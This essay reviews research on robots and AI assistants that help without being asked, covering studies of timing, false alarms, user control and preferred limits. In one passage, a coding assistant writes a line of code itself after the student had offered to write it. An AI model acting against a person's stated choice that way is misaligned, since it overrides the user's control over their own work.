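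The benchmark's right answers also come from rules and expert review, and most of its cases are synthetic. The answers record what a good salesperson should do, which may not be what the customer would have wanted. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older models, scored about 69 and 70 percent, higher than the system built for the job. Without a count of false alarms, those scores don't show which of the three a shopper would find least annoying.

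False alarms per minute are easier to convert into lost time. The ProAgent video system's rate of 0.18 a minute is about 11 an hour. If each false alarm takes up a minute of talk and the person needs another half minute to find their place, they lose about 16 minutes of every hour. At GPT-6's rate of 1.32 a minute, the same calculation gives 119 minutes lost per hour, which is impossible. The person would stop listening or switch the assistant off long before that, and would then miss its correct advice too.

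## How people respond to robots and software that help unasked

*Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) compared three robots, one of which helped only when it saw signs of trouble. Most participants liked that robot least, although holding back seems considerate given the harm unwanted help can do.

The 18 participants each sat across a table from a two-armed robot and arranged objects on a tray to match a picture. The robot already knew what the finished tray should look like. One part of the table was reserved for the person, another for the robot, and both could use the middle. Every task began with an object in the robot's part, so nobody could finish without the robot's help.

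Each person prepared a four-object tray and a six-object tray with each version of the robot. One version moved an object only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?" Another predicted the person's next steps and helped if the person didn't make the expected progress in time. The third moved an object whenever it could without getting in the person's way.

| When the robot helped | Objects it moved (four-object tray) | Objects it moved (six-object tray) | Ranked best by | Ranked worst by |
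|---|---|---|---|---|
| When asked | About half | About half | 4 people | 3 people |
| When it detected a delay | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 person | 14 people |
| Whenever it could | 2.2 | 3.0 | 13 people | 1 person |

People took longer with the robot they had to ask than with the one that helped whenever it could. When they had to choose, 12 chose to let the robot take the initiative and six chose to control it themselves.

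### Why the robot that waited did worst

Speed doesn't explain the ranking. Trays took about as long to finish with the robot that waited for a delay before helping as with the one that helped whenever it could, probably because people move objects much faster than the robot does. Some participants still described the waiting robot as "lazy" or "hesitant". One worked more slowly than usual to give it time to help.

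In a study by Baraglia and colleagues, people's ratings seemed to follow how much of the work the robot did rather than how quickly the person and robot finished. One of the five questions about interaction quality asked whether both had contributed equally, so a robot that moved only one object was likely to lose points. But the ranking, which didn't depend on that question, was just as clear.

The waiting robot had the drawbacks of the other two. People couldn't choose when it helped, and it didn't take half of the work off them. If the next object they needed was on the robot's side, they had to wait until it noticed.

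The timing may also have changed what the help implied, because a robot that steps in only after a delay is responding to a failure, while one that helps constantly would help anybody. Waiting for trouble could therefore make help more hurtful, as the research on self-esteem would suggest. But that is conjecture here, because the participants complained about laziness, not embarrassment.

We can't learn much from this about someone who might want to be left alone. The tasks were assigned, both sides knew the picture that showed the goal, and participants received a $10 gift card no matter who moved the objects. Hardly anyone takes pride in moving a cup onto a tray. Under the decision rule, acting was nearly always best because help was almost certain to be wanted and unwanted help did almost no harm.

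Baraglia and colleagues suggest that collaborative robots should ideally always be proactive, which goes well beyond this evidence. They add, more plausibly, that robots with only partial knowledge of a task should both act on their own initiative and respond to the person's requests.

### Giving up control for speed

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes two experiments in which people steered a robot arm with joysticks while the robot added its own movements. The robot had to work out from the steering which object the person wanted. In one version, it did not help until its hand was close to an object. In the other, it helped from the start by choosing movements with a low expected cost across all possible goals, much as CLIPS does.

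In the first experiment, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a glass. Early help made them significantly faster, and they noticed. But they felt significantly less in control, and one disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". They tended to prefer late help, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (late help) to 7 (early help), where 4 meant no preference, although this could be due to chance.

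When 23 people from the local community used a different robot arm to position a fork over one of three bites of food, early help was again faster, but this time people preferred it, ranking it significantly above late help. They also tried steering unaided and a fully automatic version that chose the bite for them. The automatic version was the fastest, but one person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". People felt least in control with it and tended to rank it below steering unaided.

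The difficulty of the task probably explains much of the reversal. The joystick could control only two kinds of movement at a time, and the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came first. The version that held back when unsure of the goal did so 69 percent of the time, so people had usually done the hard part before it helped. But the fork had to point downwards for every bite, so the robot could have helped with that part without knowing which bite the person wanted. An assistant could likewise help by steadying a bookshelf's frame without knowing which panel comes next. The two groups of participants also differed in their experience with robots and used different controls, so the comparison can't show how much of the reversal was due to difficulty.

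People who can't feed themselves have more to gain from a robot like this. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm feed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In every version, the participants chose the fruit. In the version where the robot had the least autonomy, they also chose how the fork picked up the fruit, when it approached and at what angle it reached their mouth. In three other versions, the robot made one of these choices itself. The researchers also had the robot make some mistakes and then correct them.

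Participants tended to prefer making the choices themselves despite the extra effort, but the differences between the versions could be due to chance. Eight more people with impairments, who watched videos of the robot, showed a similar tendency. The study is therefore weak evidence that people prefer control, though it counts against assuming that they always want a more autonomous robot.

Even the version with the least autonomy helped a lot. One participant, who owned a robot arm with no autonomous features, estimated that steering it to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth would take 45 minutes, while the average trial in the study took a minute and a half. The participants were deciding which choices to hand over to the robot, and none of them seriously considered doing without help.

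A related experiment with the same ten people compared ways of giving the robot instructions. Participants preferred speaking when they ate alone, but mostly gave higher ratings to a web page when they ate with a companion. One said the voice interrupted the conversation. How disruptive a question is therefore depends on who else is in the room as well as what the person is doing.

In one trial, people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied when they controlled the robot manually. This is better evidence that having control can matter more to people than saving effort, because the participants had three weeks to get used to the robot.

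### Levels of initiative

Researchers use the same words for different kinds of robot, which makes their results hard to compare. For Baraglia and colleagues, a "reactive" robot helps when it detects trouble. In *Helping People Through Space and Time*, a review of more than 200 papers, Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2022) use the word for a robot that responds to an explicit command. Patel and Chernova use it for a robot that knows both what the person wants and how they will go about it. That is the lowest of their three levels, which depend on how much the robot has to work out for itself:

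| Level | Does it know the goal? | Does it know how the person will pursue it? | At the bookshelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Yes | Yes | The robot has a list of every step and who will do it |
| Collaborative | Yes | No | The robot knows that it should help build the shelf, but has to predict which panel the person will pick up |
| Unprompted | No | No | The robot sees a person and a pile of planks |

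One tray robot waited for a request and another helped almost constantly, but all three belong at the collaborative level because they had information about the goal and not about the person's next move. These levels measure how much a robot has to infer, while the four levels that Kraus and colleagues use (none, notification, suggestion and intervention) measure how far an assistant goes without being asked. Designers need both measures because a robot can be too forward even when it has exact information about what someone wants, and can safely offer to help when it has very little.

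Some systems fall between the collaborative and unprompted levels. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, ProAgent can have a standing role, with permissions and limits, but no particular task. A role narrows what the assistant should look for. An app that watched only for safety problems would warn the user if the bookshelf started to tip over, but it wouldn't mention a crooked panel.

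Newman and colleagues describe an assistive robot as "autonomous in action but subordinate in goal", meaning that it decides how to help with a goal the person has chosen. This is easy when the person has stated the goal, but a robot that helps unasked has to guess it and may work towards something the person never chose.

### Testing robots against people who adapt

Researchers often test robots that help unasked on recordings of people's daily routines. They replay a recording, have the robot predict what the person will do next, and count each correct prediction as a success. Patel and Chernova argue that this exaggerates how well a robot would do in a real home, because the recorded person never reacts to it. If the robot puts a cereal bowl in the wrong place, the recording continues as if the bowl were in the right one.

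One proposed way to test robots that help unasked is closed-loop evaluation, in which the robot's actions change what happens next. The test used records of routines in three simulated households, and a language model played the user. The user could accept what the robot did, put the object back, or move it to where it was needed. Two existing methods had F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.68 on the records, but 0.22 and 0.002 with the simulated user. Each early mistake put the robot in a situation unlike those it had learned from, which led to more mistakes.

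Patel and Chernova also counted how many actions the robot saved the user. Their own method, GAP, saved a net 17.7 actions for every 100 the user would have taken alone. One of the two existing methods saved 2.1, and the other added 160. A robot that knew the user's future moves but could act only one step ahead saved 44. GAP did better than the existing methods partly because it learned which placements users accepted and avoided repeating one they had just rejected.

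GAP also made 11.7 other actions harder, usually because the user had to get an object from somewhere unexpected. Patel and Chernova report this figure separately from GAP's savings because they don't know how much extra effort each harder action takes. If it takes as much as one and a half ordinary actions, the savings disappear.

Closed-loop evaluation with a simulated user is clearly better than replaying recordings. It can show whether a robot saves work, but people may value that less than designers expect, and a simulated user can't get annoyed or wish they had made breakfast themselves. Patel and Chernova acknowledge that studies with real users are still needed to check how people adapt.

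### The Office Assistant and code completion

Microsoft's Office Assistant, released in 1997, is one of the best-known programs that helped people unasked. An animated character, usually a paper clip, watched what people did in Word and other programs and offered to help. Many users found it irritating.

Clippy, the Microsoft Office character, grew out of Lumiere, a Microsoft research project by Horvitz and others. Lumiere's prototype used probabilities to infer what users needed and whether they would want help, based on their apparent skill and on actions such as searching through menus, pausing suddenly and undoing an action. The released version left out much of this. It used fairly simple rules to decide when to offer tips and kept no lasting record of what each user already knew. Clippy's bad reputation is therefore weak evidence against inferring needs and weighing the downsides of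 offering help, since the product did little of either.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, say that many early assistants, which often relied on pre-set messages or simple models, failed because they couldn't do what users expected. They contrast the Office Assistant with GitHub Copilot, a commercial tool that suggests code while a programmer types. Programmers have generally liked it, and randomized studies found that it made them more productive.

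Better models are probably only part of the explanation. Copilot's completions appear where the programmer is already looking and concern what they are already writing. A programmer who doesn't want one can just keep typing, whereas a user has to answer an animated character's question or at least click to dismiss it. But none of these studies compared the same suggestions in both forms, so it is uncertain how much the form matters.

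### Two trials of programming assistants

Chen and colleagues tested an assistant that could suggest larger changes and point out mistakes in existing code. If the programmer stopped typing for five seconds, it could add suggestions to a chat panel, no more than once every 20 seconds. It also responded immediately if a program produced an error. Each suggestion began as a one-sentence summary, which the programmer could expand, delete or ignore.

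Sixty-five students spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that made unsolicited suggestions. They completed 12 to 18 percent more tasks with those versions. But when the assistant made suggestions more often, the share of participants who preferred it to ordinary chat fell by half, even though they still got more done. An assistant tuned only to increase output would probably interrupt more than people like.

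Part of the improvement may have come from students having less to explain, rather than from the assistants' initiative, because the ordinary assistant couldn't see their code and the others could. The version that interrupted more often also showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and its makers had removed some of the prompts that guided it. The trial is therefore good evidence that small design changes matter, but weaker evidence that people disliked the more frequent interruptions in particular.

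*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) tested a more proactive assistant, which could also write directly in a programmer's file. Eighteen computer science students did one task with an assistant that only responded to requests and two with versions that acted unasked. One of those versions showed what it was doing with a visible cursor and a short message.

| Version | Average rating for disruption (1 to 7) |
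|---|---|
| Responded only to requests | 1.6 |
| Acted unasked, without showing what it was doing | 4.6 |
| Acted unasked and showed what it was doing | 3.8 |

Both versions that helped unasked were significantly more disruptive than the one that waited for requests. The difference between the two unasked versions could be due to chance. Students spent about 19 seconds making sense of each response from the unasked versions, compared with 35 seconds for the one that waited, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster with the unasked versions.

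The researchers recorded 398 unasked interventions. Students used 53 percent of them and ignored or missed 35 percent. The other 12 percent were disruptions, meaning that the student stopped to look, found the help useless and dismissed or reversed it. That is only about one disruption per task, yet students rated this version as far more disruptive than the one that waited. A few bad interruptions may be enough to spoil a session, or the ratings may also have reflected the many messages students had to ignore.

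The assistant's interventions worked best when they followed something the student had just finished. Students used 73 percent of the interventions that came after they had pasted or changed several lines, and 67 percent of those that came after they had run a program. Interventions after a pause worked badly. The assistant treated 30 seconds without activity as a sign that the student might be stuck, but students said they were usually thinking and preferred to try the problem themselves before asking for help.

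Selecting code was also an ambiguous cue. Some students did it just to help themselves concentrate, but the assistant took it as a sign that they wanted an explanation. In another case, the assistant asked a student who should write a line of code. The student clearly offered to do it, but the assistant replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote the line itself. A strict rule against giving help that someone has refused would have prevented this.

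These trials used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models write much better code, so fewer of their suggestions would be useless. But a correct suggestion can still interrupt someone who is thinking, and even GPT-6 often spoke at the wrong moment in the ProAgent comparison.

### Choosing between silence, asking and assisting

If people want different amounts of help, an assistant could let them set the limits. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) built a browser assistant called SpotMe, which watches the screen, listens to the user and tracks the mouse. Every 15 seconds, it analyzes the last half minute and either stays silent, asks whether the user wants help, or helps directly.

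SpotMe bases the choice of whether to help on the strength of its evidence, the benefit of helping, and the downsides of staying silent and of interrupting. Horvitz's rule uses much the same considerations to calculate an expected utility, but SpotMe has a language model weigh them in words. This avoids inventing numbers but makes it harder to check whether the model weighs the same downsides consistently.

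Sixteen people used SpotMe to explore public data on fatal encounters with US police, with no set question to answer. They then looked through a log of its decisions, including some of the times it had stayed silent, and chose the most it should be allowed to do in future:

| Limit | People who chose it |
|---|---|
| Help directly, ask or stay silent | 7 |
| Ask or stay silent | 4 |
| Stay silent unless asked for help | 2 |
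| It depends on the situation | 3 |

People who allowed direct help didn't necessarily want much of it. One thought that answering a question every time would be "tedious and annoying" and preferred to ignore help they didn't need. Those who wanted SpotMe to ask first mostly wanted to finish their own thoughts. Some participants preferred direct help while a subject was new to them and questions once they knew it better. One participant who chose silence still wanted SpotMe to interrupt if they were completely misinterpreting the data.

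Some people wanted less help from SpotMe but still let it observe them. Of the nine people who let it keep using the screen, microphone and mouse, four allowed it only to ask or stay silent. One of them wanted it to follow along so that they wouldn't have to explain everything when they eventually asked for help. A single setting for how proactive an assistant should be would have forced these people to choose between being left alone and having an assistant that already knew what they were doing.

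The log also changed how people understood SpotMe's silence. Three participants had assumed that SpotMe was slow to respond or was just waiting for a question. After reading the log, they realized that it had been deciding not to interrupt. They didn't always agree with its decisions, and one responded to a decision in the log with "Don't stay silent next time".

The choices in the table are only a rough guide to what people would want at home. Everyone started with direct help allowed, which may have made them more likely to keep it, and they chose after a single session on a researcher's computer. Still, 16 people using the same assistant for the same purpose didn't agree on a limit, so no single default would have suited all of them.

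People may not be much better than software at choosing when to help unasked. Before building SpotMe, the researchers had a person secretly play the assistant for 14 other people. That person stepped in unasked 70 times, and participants took up the help 38 times, or 54 percent. This is almost the same as the 53 percent in *Assistance or Disruption?*, although the two studies used different tasks and definitions of success.

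### Explaining the conflicting results

People wanted more initiative from the tray robot and less from some of the programming assistants. The trials differ in at least five ways that could matter:

| Trial | How clear the goal was | What a mistake cost | Participants | Timing of unasked help | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing trays | Known in advance | Almost nothing | No special skill needed | Whenever possible | Most ranked it first |
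| Picking up objects with a robot arm | One of three objects | Steering against the robot | Experienced with robots | From the start | Faster, but less sense of control |
| Spearing food with a robot arm | One of three bites | Missing the bite they wanted | Local volunteers | From the start | Ranked above later help |
| Eating with a feeding robot | The person chose the food | A failed bite or an awkward approach to the mouth | People with mobility impairments | At fixed steps of the meal | No clear preference |
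| Suggestions in a chat panel | Partly visible in the code | A moment to ignore or delete them | Mostly intermediate or advanced programmers | Pauses and errors | More work done, but frequent suggestions less popular |
| Assistant that edits code | Partly visible in the code | Checking or reversing an edit | Computer science students | Pauses, edits and test runs | Much more disruptive than waiting |
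| Exploring data | No set goal | A lost thought or a biased conclusion | Varied backgrounds | Up to every 15 seconds | Mixed |

The evidence is strongest for timing, because some of it compares the same people using the same assistant at different moments. Students used help more after running a program than after finishing a block of code, when they ignored about half of the messages. But this difference may partly reflect how useful the messages were. After a program fails, the assistant has an error to explain, whereas many of its messages about finished code merely acknowledged the work.

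The robot-arm experiments also support the idea that timing matters, and suggest that an assistant that waits to be certain can help too late. This seems to conflict with the programmers' dislike of interruptions, but the robot added its help to a movement the person was already making, so they didn't have to stop and read anything.

People's responses probably differed largely because their goals were clearer in some studies than in others, but the evidence is indirect because no trial compared a known goal with an unknown one while keeping everything else the same. The tray robot could hardly put an object in the wrong place, whereas the automatic feeding robot sometimes chose the wrong marshmallow. In the data exploration, participants were still working out what they wanted to know, so a suggestion could change their goal as well as help them reach it. One participant turned off SpotMe's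 interpretations because they didn't want it to "tell me what to think about these patterns".

The effect of reversibility is more speculative. Deleting a suggestion from a chat panel is easier than finding and undoing an edit, which may be why the chat panel seems to have caused less trouble. But the two programming trials also used different models, tasks and questions, so their results can't be compared directly. The feeding study provides a small clue about stakes, since participants would tolerate errors in about 30 percent of attempts to pick up food but 25 percent of attempts to bring it to their mouths.

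It is also unclear how much expertise matters. SpotMe's users predicted that they would want less direct help as they became more familiar with a subject, but this change was not measured. In the feeding study, the six people with the most limited mobility rated the robot as significantly more useful than the other four did. This supports the idea that need matters, but a person can need a lot of help and still be an expert at directing it.

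None of these trials deliberately varied whether people wanted to do the task themselves, which matters most in the bookshelf case. A simple experiment could test this by telling half the participants that they will have to build a second shelf alone the next day. If those participants still preferred the robot that helped whenever it could, the tray result would be much more convincing.
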